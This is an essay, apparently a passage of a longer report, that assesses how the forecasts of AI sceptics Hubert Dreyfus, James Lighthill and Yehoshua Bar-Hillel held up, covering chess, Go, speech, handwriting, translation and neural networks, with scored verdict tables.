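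Dreyfus did change his mind about checkers. In 1965 he classed it as simple formal because he thought a program could explore all the possibilities as far as twenty moves ahead. Papert calculated that even with only five legal moves at each turn, twenty moves give 5²⁰ lines, or about 95 trillion. A computer that examined a million lines a second would take three years over a single move, so checkers differed from chess only in degree. The 1972 table leaves checkers out of the simple formal area, and Dreyfus cites the best checkers program as a case where heuristics work to some extent on complex formal problems. Papert may have persuaded him, since the acknowledgements thank Papert, among others, for making the book harder to dismiss.

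Dreyfus's forecasts for associationistic and simple formal tasks were correct, but they deserve little credit because programs already did many of these tasks in 1965 and the optimists expected the same results.

### Was the field stalling?

Dreyfus saw work on game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition follow the same course. Researchers succeeded early with easy cases, announced high hopes, and then ran into trouble. The chess program that Newell, Shaw and Simon described in 1958 lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960, and Dreyfus knew of no improvement to it since. Feigenbaum and Feldman, the editors of a well-known anthology of AI papers, defined progress as movement towards the ultimate goal. Dreyfus wrote that by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the moon.

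Papert denied that the field had stagnated. Dreyfus had taken most of his programs from that same anthology, a 1963 collection of the earliest work, and he mistook a shift to specialised technical problems for a loss of momentum. One of Dreyfus's complaints became outdated especially quickly. He had written that machines able to read books and journals were receding over the horizon while the moon project was well under way. Papert answered in January 1968 that one could buy several dozen kinds of print reader, and that the difficulty was making them cheaper per word than human transcribers.

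Still, researchers did abandon the General Problem Solver, and machine translation went badly for a long time. But chess and print reading improved within three years. If Dreyfus's claim covers roughly the decade after 1965, the evidence is mixed and doesn't settle whether he was right.

Armstrong and colleagues judge Dreyfus more generously. They credit him with spotting the cycle of success, excitement and difficulty, seeing how hard ambiguity would be for computers, and predicting that the optimism of 1965 would fade. They say he was often right, and for the right reasons. They also credit him with foreseeing that decent chess computers were a long way off, but this is hard to accept because a computer beat him at chess two years later.

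### Chess and Go

Richard Greenblatt wrote the chess program Mac Hack at MIT, and by 1967 it played creditable tournament chess. Seymour Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play it, and Dreyfus lost heavily. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game, adding only Dreyfus's 1965 statement that no chess program could play even amateur chess.

Dreyfus protested that he had been reporting the state of the art, not making a prediction, and he repeated this in a note to his 1972 book. He was right about the wording. But he had used the weakness of chess programs as evidence that AI was close to its limit, and Papert put a dilemma to him. If Greenblatt's program was a significant development, then Dreyfus had been wrong to say that such developments would need a new kind of computer. If it was not significant because it could not beat the world champion, then the limit was above most people's ability,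 and researchers who hoped for ordinary human competence were not deluding themselves.

Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in May 1997 removed most of the doubt about chess. It won mainly by counting out, examining about 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus had conceded in 1965 that his objection was only practical for a finite game like chess, but he never asked how the practical limits might change. Papert complained that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without considering what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity could do.

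Better search helped as much as faster hardware. Once a chess program has found one reply that makes a move worse than an alternative it has already examined, it can skip the other replies to that move without changing its choice. If the program examines the best moves first, this cuts a six-move search from 729 million lines to about 2 × 30³, or 54,000. Dreyfus's complaint about heuristics only half applies to this shortcut, because it excludes no good moves but the growth remains exponential. In the best case, a program can look about twice as far ahead with the same amount of computation.

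Go was a better test of his views. A typical position allows around 250 legal moves, so looking two moves ahead gives 62,500 lines, compared with 900 in chess. Counting out doesn't work with that many lines, and for decades Go programs lost to good amateurs. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaGo used one neural network to pick out promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, and it searched only the lines that looked worthwhile. Its designers had trained the networks on games between people and on games the program played against itself.

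In 1972 Dreyfus wrote that chess programs needed something like a master's ability to see promising and threatening areas on the board. He found it hard to say what that could be, "given the discrete nature of all computer calculations". AlphaGo's networks later did something very like it in Go, using only discrete calculations. Dreyfus was right about what the programs lacked, but wrong to conclude that a digital computer could not have it.

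He was also right, for a while, about what people and computers could do together. In 1965 he suggested that a chess player who picked out the interesting area of the board and left the counting to a machine "would be a formidable opponent". In 1998 Kasparov played an exhibition match in which both players consulted computers. In 2005 two American amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. Chess programs then became so strong that the human partner had little to contribute. The change is hard to date, but by the late 2010s a player who overruled the program was usually making a mistake. A person with a computer is still formidable, but not because each supplies something the other lacks, as Dreyfus meant.

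### Hard theorems

The other main complex formal task was proving theorems whose proofs no mechanical procedure can find. In 1972, Dreyfus listed the failure to prove any interesting theorems among the signs of trouble. He did mention one success, a program called Semi-Automated Mathematics, which had solved an open problem in lattice theory, a branch of algebra. A mathematician chose its starting formulas, watched it work, and added or deleted formulas when it began producing trivial results. Dreyfus presented this as the right way to use a computer, with the person judging what was relevant.

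For a long time that was a fair description of how mathematicians used computers. By November 2026, AI systems had settled several famous open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. A mathematician guided the approach to that proof, so the partnership arguably survived. But finding the proof took far more than rapid calculation, and the AI supplied much of what Dreyfus had reserved for the mathematician. Together with Deep Blue and AlphaGo, these results show that Dreyfus was wrong to forecast that computers would handle complex formal tasks only to a small extent.

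### Neural networks and the digital computer

The non-formal area mattered most to Dreyfus, and his prediction there was the most extreme. He called its tasks totally intractable, and his table of the kinds of program suited to each area lists "None" for it. He added that machines able to do such things "could not be digital computers". Neural networks have recognised varied and distorted images well since about 2012, and since 2022 the public has used language models that answer riddles, follow loosely worded instructions and translate. All of them run on digital computers. Both claims were wrong, although it took nearly fifty years to show it. Anyone who relied on them in the meantime would have lost very little, but Dreyfus gave reasons of principle and set no time limit, so it would be too generous to say that his claims held for a time.

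Dreyfus can reasonably be defended. The programs he studied followed hand-written rules, whereas the systems that eventually handled language learn from examples, which is how he said people learn non-formal activities. He also quoted with approval Shannon's idea of a computer that would naturally work with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities", which is a fair description of a neural network.

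Neural networks also get round his three arguments in a way he might have liked. Training adjusts a network's weights so that everything in the input can affect the result at once, though most of it has very little effect. The network thus avoids the horse-race dilemma, because it neither checks every fact nor excludes some beforehand. The regress of planning programs stops because the trainers supply a single measurable target, such as predicting the next word, and the network learns to distinguish the essential from the inessential through a very large number of small adjustments towards that target. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, which it revises several times in the light of the surrounding words, so no word needs an exact meaning before the others have one.

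The problem with the defence is that Dreyfus considered learning in 1965 and rejected it. He wrote that the only way to make a computer understand natural language was to program it to learn about the world. Two pages later he argued that learning a language already requires the uniquely human abilities, so nobody could use learning to get round the problem. His bibliography lists nothing by Frank Rosenblatt, who had trained a simple neural network called the perceptron to classify patterns in the 1950s. Dreyfus had good evidence about one way of programming a computer, but he drew a conclusion about digital computers in general.

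Neural networks are also digital machines in Dreyfus's own sense. Each number in a network takes one of a limited set of values, and the computer handles it by exact rules. Those rules can still produce results that are graded, approximate and sensitive to context at the level of words and images. Dreyfus assumed that a machine built from definite steps must deal in definite concepts. Papert called a similar argument a pun, because a symbol can be definite as a mark on paper and still stand for an unknown number.

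Papert was also partly wrong. He was right that capacity mattered and that failures in very small experiments proved little. But he made fun of "romantic" researchers who expected intelligence to emerge from machines that organised themselves or started with random connections. He thought intelligence came from a large amount of knowledge and well-defined operations on it. Large neural networks start from random weights and organise themselves during training, so in 1968 both men dismissed something close to the approach that eventually worked.

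### What he revised

The defence works better for the 1972 book. There Dreyfus says at one point that he has argued only against the current attempt to program computers with a fully formed adult intelligence. Whether a "child computer" could learn its way there was a question beyond the psychology and computing of the day. Read this way, his criticism is about a method, and it held up, because nobody has produced anything like general adult intelligence by writing out the rules.

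But Dreyfus made much bolder claims in the same chapter. He thought further significant progress in AI "extremely unlikely", and he argued that a machine would need a body to be at home in the world and so to use a natural language. In 1965 he had mentioned the body in a footnote and declined to defend the idea, but by 1972 it was one of his main arguments. As a claim about performance it has failed, because language models use natural language without having bodies. If using a language means really understanding it, no performance could settle the matter, and the dispute becomes the one Searle started.

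Dreyfus also wrote in the book that the risk was not the arrival of super-intelligent computers but of "subintelligent human beings", who would come to think of themselves as machines and grow more like them. He set aside the danger from intelligent machines because he believed he had shown that no known method could produce them, and that reason largely no longer holds. His warning about people cannot be tested, because he did not say how to recognise a subintelligent human being.

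In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued that beginners rely on rules while experts respond to whole situations from experience, so an expert system might become competent but would not equal a real expert. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), they said that neural networks might work. They described Rosenblatt's programme as using the computer to run a model of an idealised brain, and did not object that the computer was digital. This amounts to giving up the 1965 claim, though they did not say so.

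Their new doubt was about how neural networks generalise. A network has to recognise new cases as the same type as its training examples, but any set of examples fits many definitions of the type. People asked to continue a sequence face the same problem, and they agree on the answer only because they share a sense of what is simple and reasonable. A designer can restrict a network to sensible generalisations in one context, but then the intelligence is the designer's and will not carry over to other contexts. Dreyfus and Dreyfus concluded that, to learn as people do, a network would have to share our needs, desires and emotions, and have a humanlike body that could suffer injury. They suggested that neural networks might simply be getting "a deserved chance to fail".

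Judging what is relevant was a real difficulty for computers, but language models seem to have overcome much of it without a body. A likely reason is that they learn from an enormous amount of writing by people who do have bodies and needs, and who show in almost every sentence what they consider relevant. Dreyfus could fairly have answered that the models' sense of relevance comes from ours, but a digital computer would still have acquired it from examples.

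In 1992 Dreyfus reissued his old book as *What Computers Still Can't Do*, with a long new introduction. Penguin Random House describes it as assessing the neural networks that had "transformed the field". Dreyfus raised the problem of generalisation again and evidently stood by his original claim. In 2007 he said, "I figure I won and it's over", according to the encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*. If he meant symbolic AI, he was largely right. That year he also published a paper on attempts to build AI on the philosopher Martin Heidegger's ideas, and he maintained that success would require a model of a body very much like ours. He died in April 2017, a year after AlphaGo's match and five years before ChatGPT.

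Philosophers sympathetic to this tradition still emphasise the body. Anthony Chemero, for example, argued in 2023 that language models differ from human cognition because they are not embodied. He may well be right, but his claim is weaker than the ones Dreyfus made in 1965 and 1972. A machine can work differently from people and still do the tasks Dreyfus said it could not do.

### The verdicts

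Armstrong and colleagues concluded in 2014 that Dreyfus went wrong mainly by pushing his predictions to extremes. In his 1965 paper, for example, Dreyfus wrote that only experiments could show how far faster machines and better programs might go, and that the boundary "may be near". Twenty pages later, having reported no new experiments, he wrote that it "is near" and that continued optimism bordered on self-delusion. The cautious version would have been a reasonable guess, but the final claim failed, and every later success in the non-formal and complex formal areas counts against it.

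Dreyfus gave no dates, so the verdicts below allow about a decade for his claim that progress was stalling and set no time limit for his claims about what digital computers could do in principle.

| Claim | Verdict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Associationistic and simple formal tasks are programmable (1965) | Held up | Programs already did many of them |
| Complex formal tasks are programmable only to a small extent (1965) | Failed | Deep Blue in 1997, AlphaGo in 2016, the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 |
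| Non-formal tasks are totally intractable (1965) | Failed | Image recognition from about 2012, language models from 2022 |
| Machines for informal tasks could not be digital computers (1965) | Failed | The same systems run on digital computers |
| Progress was stalling (1965) | Undecided | Chess and print reading improved; translation and general problem solving did not |
| The boundary is near (1965) | Failed | Mac Hack cast doubt on it in 1967, and later systems went far beyond it |
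| A chess player with a machine would be formidable (1965) | Held for a time | Human-computer teams did well from 1998, until programs no longer needed the human |
| Programming in a fully formed adult intelligence will not work (1972) | Held up | Systems with broad abilities learned them from examples |
| A machine that uses natural language needs a body (1972) | Failed | Language models have none |
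| The risk is subintelligent people, not super-intelligent computers (1972) | Cannot be scored | He gave no test for it |

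## Was Lighthill right that general AI research would fail?

Lighthill's forecasts are easier to score than Dreyfus's because he gave a time frame. He gave his view of "the next twenty-five years" and considered anything beyond the end of the century too uncertain to mention, let alone to base a funding decision on. By about 1997, when that period ended, several of his forecasts had held, including the one that mattered most to his case, but two of the most specific had failed.

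### Thirty-nine days' work

The report was less independent than it looked. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, shows from Lighthill's papers that the Science Research Council gave him a preliminary steer. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) describes the steer as quite strong and mentions the council's concerns about cost. Researchers at Edinburgh were pressing for a DEC-10, the American computer that most AI laboratories in the United States used. Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* says more bluntly that the council wanted grounds for withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in Britain.

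Lighthill probably needed little steering, since Agar finds that he believed throughout his career that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. His low opinion of research without an application is therefore weak evidence that the research was bad, though this doesn't affect whether his forecasts came true.

Lighthill sorted the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, meaning machines that replace people at particular jobs, such as reading print, translating or assembling products. Category C was computer studies of the central nervous system, which ranged from models of parts of the brain to theories of memory and language. Category B connected the other two, and the letter stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". Lighthill used "robot" to mean anything that imitates a human ability without doing a useful job, so this category included chess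 programs and programs that talked about toy blocks, as well as machines with cameras and arms.

Automation could be part of engineering, and brain modelling part of biology and psychology, so AI as a single subject depended on the bridge between them. Lighthill found neither good results in that bridging work nor good reasons for doing it. He probably did not invent this scheme. Agar points out that Michie, in a 1964 survey for the same council, had drawn the field as a dumbbell with a question mark on the bridge joining its two ends.

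### From the combinatorial explosion to narrow programs

Lighthill's argument starts from the claim that the combinatorial explosion would overwhelm any general-purpose program with a large store of knowledge, and that faster computers would help little. In the 1950s researchers had hoped to prove theorems by running general procedures from mathematical logic. By the time of his report, those most involved emphasised that the explosion rapidly cancelled any gain in computing power.

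Lighthill concluded that programs do well in proportion to how much detailed knowledge of one subject people build into them. His best example was DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of molecules from the output of a mass spectrometer. It succeeded because its makers had studied the chemistry in great detail, and none of that chemistry would help a program play chess. If he was right, AI researchers should work alongside chemists or production engineers, and a general science of intelligence has little to offer either group.

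This is hard to fault as a description of symbolic AI in 1972, and the expert systems of the 1980s closely followed the same approach. But the argument depends on the assumption that people have to supply the knowledge, one subject at a time. If a machine could learn it from examples, a single method might work for many subjects. Lighthill had considered learning and believed that it would also fail because of the combinatorial explosion.

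Lighthill also underestimated what a general method could do without much knowledge. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who agreed with most of the report, cited a theorem by Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael as an exception in his published comment on it. Their search method, known as A*, always extends the partial route with the lowest total of distance covered and estimated distance remaining. The theorem shows that if the estimate never exceeds the true distance, the first complete route the method selects is the shortest. Lighthill wrote that such a program needs a stored human estimate of how near each point is to the goal, but on a road map the program can calculate the straight-line distance itself. Di Tomaso (2021), in *How to fail and be successful*, notes that mapping and navigation software still uses A*. Needham doubted that there were many more such principles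 to find.

### Handwriting

Lighthill wrote that the recognition of handwritten characters "appears completely out of reach". That claim was too strong even in 1972. In 1966 IBM released a machine that read hand-printed digits, and from 1968 Japanese post offices sorted letters with Toshiba machines that read postcodes written in boxes.

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a neural network on 7,291 digits from handwritten American postcodes. It misread 102 of 2,007 new digits, an error rate of 5%. By 1998 the group had achieved an error rate of 0.8% on a larger standard test, and banks were already using its networks to read cheques. Another group's network reached 0.23% on that test in 2012, about as good as a person.

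Joined-up writing took longer, because the program also has to find where one letter ends and the next begins. In 2009 a leading neural network still misread about a quarter of the words in scanned lines of ordinary handwriting. Lighthill's forecast was about characters, and it failed, but he would have been right if he had said that machines would not reliably read joined-up handwriting before 2000.

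### Speech

Lighthill's forecast about speech recognition was more precise. He thought a program might improve by hearing more and more people say the same words, but that this was feasible only for a tiny vocabulary "like the decimal digits". ARPA, the American military's research agency, had just begun a five-year project to recognise connected speech using 1,000 words. Harpy, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, met that target in 1976. It had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and misunderstood about 5% of test sentences, although it accepted only a narrow range of sentences and needed some adjustment to each speaker.

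Sphinx, which Kai-Fu Lee completed at Carnegie Mellon in 1988, is a direct counterexample. It was trained on recordings of about a hundred people and could then recognise continuous speech from other people, with a vocabulary of 997 words. It got about 6% of words wrong when a grammar ruled out most word sequences, and 29% without a grammar. By then, IBM's Tangora had taken dictation with a vocabulary of 20,000 words, if the speaker paused after each word. In 1997, the target year of Lighthill's forecasts, shops began selling Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which took continuous dictation on a home computer.

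The programs avoided the combinatorial explosion with a method that Andrew Viterbi had published in 1967 for decoding signals. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 1,000⁵ possible five-word sentences, which is a thousand million million, even without the problem of where each word begins. But if the likelihood of each word depends only on the sound and on the word before it, the program can go through the sentence one word at a time. For each of the 1,000 words that might come next, it keeps only the most likely sequence ending in that word. Each word after the first takes 1,000 × 1,000 comparisons, so the whole sentence takes about four million, and the program still finds the most likely sentence.

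The assumption is false, since speakers plan more than one word ahead, but it was good enough to be useful. The likelihoods came from recordings and text, so nobody had to enter them by hand. Lighthill had treated the combinatorial explosion as a property of the problem, but it depended partly on how a program represented the problem. Meyer (2018), in *A Popperian Falsification of Artificial Intelligence*, went much further than Lighthill and claimed that the explosion still refutes AI, including neural networks. He expected more and more of the best chess players to beat computers, but chess programs have drawn further ahead.

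Casual conversation remained difficult for a long time. In the mid-1990s the best systems got more than 40% of the words wrong in recorded telephone calls. In 2011 Microsoft researchers used a neural network with many layers to cut the error rate on one set of calls from 27.4% to 18.5%, and in 2016 Microsoft reached 5.9% on another set, matching professional transcribers. Lighthill's forecast was about vocabulary size, and it had failed long before these results.

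### The rest of the forecasts in 1997

Lighthill's most important forecast was that nobody in the 20th century would build a highly general system that could both learn and make good use of a large store of knowledge. He presented this as the general conclusion of people who had studied the work, and he plainly shared it. He was right. Deep Blue could only play chess, and the largest attempt to give a computer common sense, Doug Lenat's Cyc project, relied on people typing in the facts. But someone who always predicted failure would have made the same forecast, so the forecast is weaker evidence of insight than it might seem.

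Lighthill's forecast did at least contradict people who knew the field better than he did. He quotes letters from unnamed "able and respected scientists". One described an all-purpose intelligence with knowledge on a human scale as a possibility for the 1980s. Another wrote of machine intelligence exceeding human intelligence by 2000. The writers could say that they had only called these things possible, but Lighthill took their statements as predictions, and neither came true.

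His judgement of a single program was more impressive. In 1970 Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at MIT, wrote SHRDLU, a program that could discuss coloured blocks on a table in ordinary English, carry out instructions and ask for clarification when they were ambiguous. Some discouraged researchers told Lighthill that it had restored their optimism. He clearly enjoyed the thesis, but pointed out that the program needed a large computer and very sophisticated programming to hold a slow conversation about a very narrow subject. He predicted that the combinatorial explosion would "violently" oppose extending it to wider subjects. Nobody extended it far, and Winograd later gave up the approach. Language models now converse about nearly everything, but they work differently, so Lighthill's claim about SHRDLU's method still stands.

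Lighthill thought translation programs were unlikely to become versatile enough to be commercially valuable. In 1997 translation programs were selling, but mostly to people who could accept a rough draft, so he was more right than wrong. He also called the 1970s the wrong decade to start work on teaching programs that converse with pupils, and no such program was in ordinary classroom use by 1980.

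Lighthill was also sometimes too optimistic, usually about conventional engineering. He thought existing image analysis methods had brought automatic checking of cervical smears within reach, but American regulators did not approve the first machines to recheck smears until 1995, and one of them used neural networks.

Lighthill's broadest forecast was that AI would break up as a field. He expected work on automation and on the brain to make substantial progress and grow closer to engineering and biology, while robot building lost prestige and then money. Much of this happened. By 1997, researchers in speech, vision and robotics had their own conferences, and many avoided the term AI. But AI still had its own societies, textbooks and university courses.

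Neural networks also linked brain research to practical automation, which Lighthill thought the bridge category had failed to do. In 1972 he gave cautious approval to theorists who studied them as models of memory and classification, and he placed this work with the brain studies in category C. Rumelhart, who helped make networks with several layers practical in 1986, was a psychologist, and LeCun's digit reader borrowed part of its design from discoveries about the visual cortex. Within ten years of 1986, banks were using an idea from category C for a category A job. The same type of network now handles text, images and speech, which is even further from Lighthill's picture, but that development came after his deadline and does not count against him.

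### The replies

In April 1973 the council published the survey, with replies from four scientists, as *Artificial intelligence* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Michie objected partly to Lighthill's method. Lighthill's list of fifty names includes McCarthy, Minsky and other leading Americans, but according to Michie, Lighthill had read their work without asking for their opinions. Michie also implied that Lighthill had visited Edinburgh without asking to see its robot, which could soon assemble a toy car from a heap of parts.

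Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, gave the fullest reply. He proposed that B should stand for basic research. Its aim was to discover which mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour, regardless of whether any animal uses them or any factory needs them. Michie compared robots to wind tunnels. He argued that the science of aerodynamics connects aircraft design with the study of birds, and that nobody would say building wind tunnels does. He admitted that the equivalent science for intelligence was primitive.

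McCarthy made the same objection in 1974. Lighthill's categories left out what McCarthy considered the main work of the field, the study of problem solving independent of any application or any brain, so Lighthill did not address the position he needed to refute. Sutherland added that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years, and that one "simply cannot know at this stage" whether heuristics could overcome it for large stores of knowledge.

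These objections look strong today. General methods did exist and turned out to matter more than knowledge of particular subjects. But the transformer, the design behind most current language models, gives Lighthill's view some support, because Google researchers developed it in 2017 for a practical purpose, machine translation.

Lighthill's opponents were much less successful at picking the methods that would work. To show how crude the field had once been, Sutherland described the idea of recognising patterns by treating measurements of a picture as coordinates and dividing up the resulting space. McCarthy wrote that statistical decision theory had turned out to have little relevance to AI. Modern image recognition combines both ideas, but a neural network learns what to measure. Sutherland and McCarthy were right that there was a general subject to study, but they expected it to consist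 mainly of ways to represent knowledge in symbols.

McCarthy was right about one of Lighthill's comparisons. Lighthill had praised an automatic landing system that used classical control engineering rather than AI and met a required failure rate of less than one in ten million. McCarthy answered that the system had radio signals to follow and a clear, straight runway. He said that landing on an unmarked dirt strip with cows on it would need AI, as would driving a car in traffic. Self-driving cars now rely heavily on neural networks to interpret sensor data.

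The two sides met at the Royal Institution in London in June 1973 for a television programme that the BBC listed as *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*. That title is bolder than the report, which makes no claims about the next century. Michie, McCarthy and Richard Gregory, a neuropsychologist from Bristol, spoke against Lighthill. Di Tomaso thought their defence appeared weak and that only McCarthy insisted machine intelligence was achievable in a manageable time.

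McCarthy's notes for the evening, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), are more modest. He allowed that human-level intelligence might take a long time and asked why anyone should declare failure after twenty-five years. To defend research on chess, he asked whether Lighthill would want geneticists to work on elephants rather than fruit flies. He also listed a complaint he considered legitimate, that too many researchers were satisfied with making a computer do something new and never asked what it showed about intelligence. In his review the next year, he described the field as "only moderately successful" so far. He and Lighthill disagreed mainly about whether the field's failures were a reason to stop, and less about what it had achieved.

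### Did the forecast help to bring itself about?

A forecast that a field will fail can make it fail if the field's funders act on it. Lighthill knew this, and noted that the council's decisions would strongly affect AI's future in Britain. He said he was trying to look at the world as a whole.

The report clearly damaged AI research in Britain. Di Tomaso writes that the field disappeared from most British universities. The next large effort followed a review meeting in September 1982 and became part of the government's Alvey programme for computing. In October 1982 Needham, who had supported Lighthill ten years earlier, and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer recommended strengthening the Edinburgh group. According to Agar, Lighthill wrote that November that the reorganisation after his report had greatly helped AI at Edinburgh, while Michie "moved to the sidelines". In 1986 Lighthill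 told an interviewer that AI had developed very much as he had forecast.

Historians are less sure about the effect abroad. Agar notes that others have called the report a major cause of the slowdown, but his own study is mostly about why Lighthill wrote what he did. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, it is unclear whether an attack on one controversial British laboratory caused an international collapse, or whether there was a collapse at all. Membership of the main American interest group for AI grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. The big American laboratories did lose some of their freedom when Congress passed a law in 1973 that stopped ARPA from funding work without a direct military use, but Congress did so because it was worried about military influence on universities.

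We can't observe what would have happened without Lighthill's report, but we can look at places where he had little influence. Michie estimated that the American research effort was at least twenty times the British one. On that figure, closing every British laboratory would have left more than 95% of the two countries' research going on. The report was known in America, where eleven researchers from four institutions wrote to the council in May 1973 after seeing it, but American funders did not follow Lighthill's advice. In the 1980s governments paid for what Communications of the ACM calls an AI bubble, and Japan spent ten years on its Fifth Generation project, which was meant to produce computers that could reason with large stores of knowledge. After all that spending there was still no general learning system in 1997, so it is hard to argue that Lighthill's report was the reason.

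Budget figures may understate the loss, because a small field can depend on a few people. Geoffrey Hinton was a doctoral student at Edinburgh in the 1970s, working on neural networks under Christopher Longuet-Higgins, one of the scientists who replied to Lighthill. Hinton had trouble finding funding in Britain and left for California, where his work with Rumelhart helped to revive neural networks. Better British funding might have brought that revival forward by a few years, or the money might have gone to symbolic AI, as most of it did elsewhere.

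Lighthill therefore deserves credit for his technical forecasts about the world as a whole, but not for predicting the decline of robot research in Britain, because nobody can tell how much of it he foresaw and how much he caused. A good warning can have the opposite problem, since people may act on it and prevent the predicted outcome.

In the table below, "held up" includes forecasts whose wording was limited to a period, since nothing that happens later can make them false.

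| Claim | Verdict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| AI will split into separate fields | Undecided | Specialities drifted apart by 1997, but AI kept its institutions and neural networks crossed the divisions |
| No general learning system with a large store of knowledge in the 20th century | Held up | None existed by 2000; language models came about two decades later |
| Programs succeed in proportion to the detailed knowledge people build in | Undecided | Expert systems fitted the rule; speech recognition and cheque reading did not |
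| Recognising handwritten characters is completely out of reach | Failed | Machines read digits in the 1960s and cheques in the 1990s |
| Learning from many speakers works only for tiny vocabularies | Failed | Sphinx handled 997 words in 1988 |
| Prospects are poor for versatile, commercially valuable translation programs | Held for a time | Programs in 1997 gave mostly rough drafts; later ones translate well |
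| Winograd's methods will not extend to wide subjects | Held up | Nobody extended them far, and language models work differently |
| The 1970s are too early for conversational teaching programs | Held up | None reached ordinary classrooms in that decade |
| Robot research will lose prestige and money, as applied to Britain | Cannot be scored | The report helped to cause it |
| All-purpose intelligence in the 1980s (unnamed scientist) | Failed | Nothing of the kind existed by 1990 |
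| Machines beyond human intelligence by 2000 (unnamed scientist) | Failed | Computers surpassed people only at narrow tasks |

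## How did sceptics who worked in the field do?

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel reckoned that in June 1952 he was probably the only person in the world spending more than half his time on machine translation. He had started at MIT the year before, and that month he held the first conference on the subject there. By 1958, governments were spending about $3 million a year on the research. Bar-Hillel visited almost all the major American groups that autumn and concluded that many of them were pursuing a goal they would never reach. Unlike Dreyfus and Lighthill, who had to learn about AI to criticise it, he had helped to found the field he was criticising. Cases like his can help test whether technical standing makes a critic more reliable.

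### The box in the pen

In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) argued that no machine could, without human editing, translate as well as an average qualified translator. In his example, Little John is looking for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." In English a pen can be a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play, and a translator into almost any other language has to choose. Readers choose the playpen without hesitation because they know roughly how big toy boxes, writing pens and playpens are. No dictionary or grammar of the time gave a machine that knowledge, and Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work out the meaning.

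His colleagues replied that someone could simply give the machine the facts. Bar-Hillel thought this would take a universal encyclopaedia, and that even this would not be enough. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on for ever. Nobody can have memorised all these facts, so people must infer them when needed, and he knew of no serious proposal for making a machine do the same. Macklovitch (1995) makes a similar point about the pen example, where the machine needs both the sizes and a way to reason about what fits inside what.

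Bar-Hillel also did not think that more context would help. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research, suggested that looking at enough words on either side of an ambiguous word would make its meaning clear. Bar-Hillel answered that this works only for an intelligent reader.

He also expected early success to mislead people about how much work remained. By his figures, a twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible English renderings. A program that settled sixteen of the words and left three choices for each of the other four would reduce these to 3⁴ = 81. He predicted that the remaining work would still take many times as much effort, and that a few per cent would always be out of reach.

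It is unclear what time horizon Bar-Hillel had in mind. At one point he wrote that the goal would not be reached "in the foreseeable future". But in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, the survey to which the pen argument is an appendix, Bar-Hillel (1960) also claimed to have nearly demonstrated that it was unattainable "altogether". Two years later, in *The Future of Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1962) said that machines would never approach the quality of qualified translators, even on scientific texts. His claim about the foreseeable future therefore needs to be judged separately from his claim that the goal could never be reached.

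Frustratingly, he had a good idea of what a solution would require. Bar-Hillel (1953) wrote that accurate automatic translation would take trillions of bits of storage, programs that could learn, or some of both. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion weights, which at 16 bits each come to 2.8 trillion bits. In the 1960 survey he added that machines unable to learn, in a sophisticated sense, would never consistently translate well. That claim about a method has held up. But he left learning machines out of his forecasts as speculation, and in 1962 he called the idea of using them for translation premature at best. That was fair, but a premature technique may work later, so he had no basis for saying "never".

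### From ALPAC to language models

In April 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up a committee, known as ALPAC, to advise the American agencies that were paying for translation research. Its chairman was John Pierce of Bell Labs, who had been the sceptic on the 1961 panel with McCarthy and Minsky. According to Hutchins (1996), two other members, Anthony Oettinger and David Hays, were former translation researchers who had become disillusioned. Oettinger (1963) had already endorsed the main outlines of Bar-Hillel's critique.

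ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) reprints four programs' translations of the same Russian article on space biology. One program translated the Russian for "guinea pigs", literally "little sea pigs", as "maritime piglets". In a separate test on physics texts, people reading unedited machine output were 21% slower than readers of human translations and scored 29% lower on comprehension. The committee concluded that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text, and that none was "in immediate prospect".

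ALPAC's evidence also counted against Bar-Hillel's one optimistic forecast. He had thought that translation centres combining computers with human editors could become competitive within three to five years, given a concentrated and well-organised effort. When a Georgetown University group tried this in 1962, the edited translations took slightly longer than ordinary human ones and cost more. Editing machine output became a normal way to translate only decades later.

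Hutchins writes that the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years, so its forecast, like Lighthill's, may have been partly self-fulfilling. But the cut probably made little difference to whether the forecast proved right. The Georgetown project had received no money since 1963, and groups in Texas and Detroit and researchers in other countries carried on into the 1970s. None of them had a general, high-quality system by 1980.

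The committee printed a letter from Victor Yngve, who took over the MIT project when Bar-Hillel left. Yngve agreed that machine translation was useless without editing, but he was convinced that fully automatic translation would come one day. He would not guess when, because it depended on basic knowledge that nobody had. He risked little by leaving out a date, but his prediction has held up better than Bar-Hillel's that it would never come.

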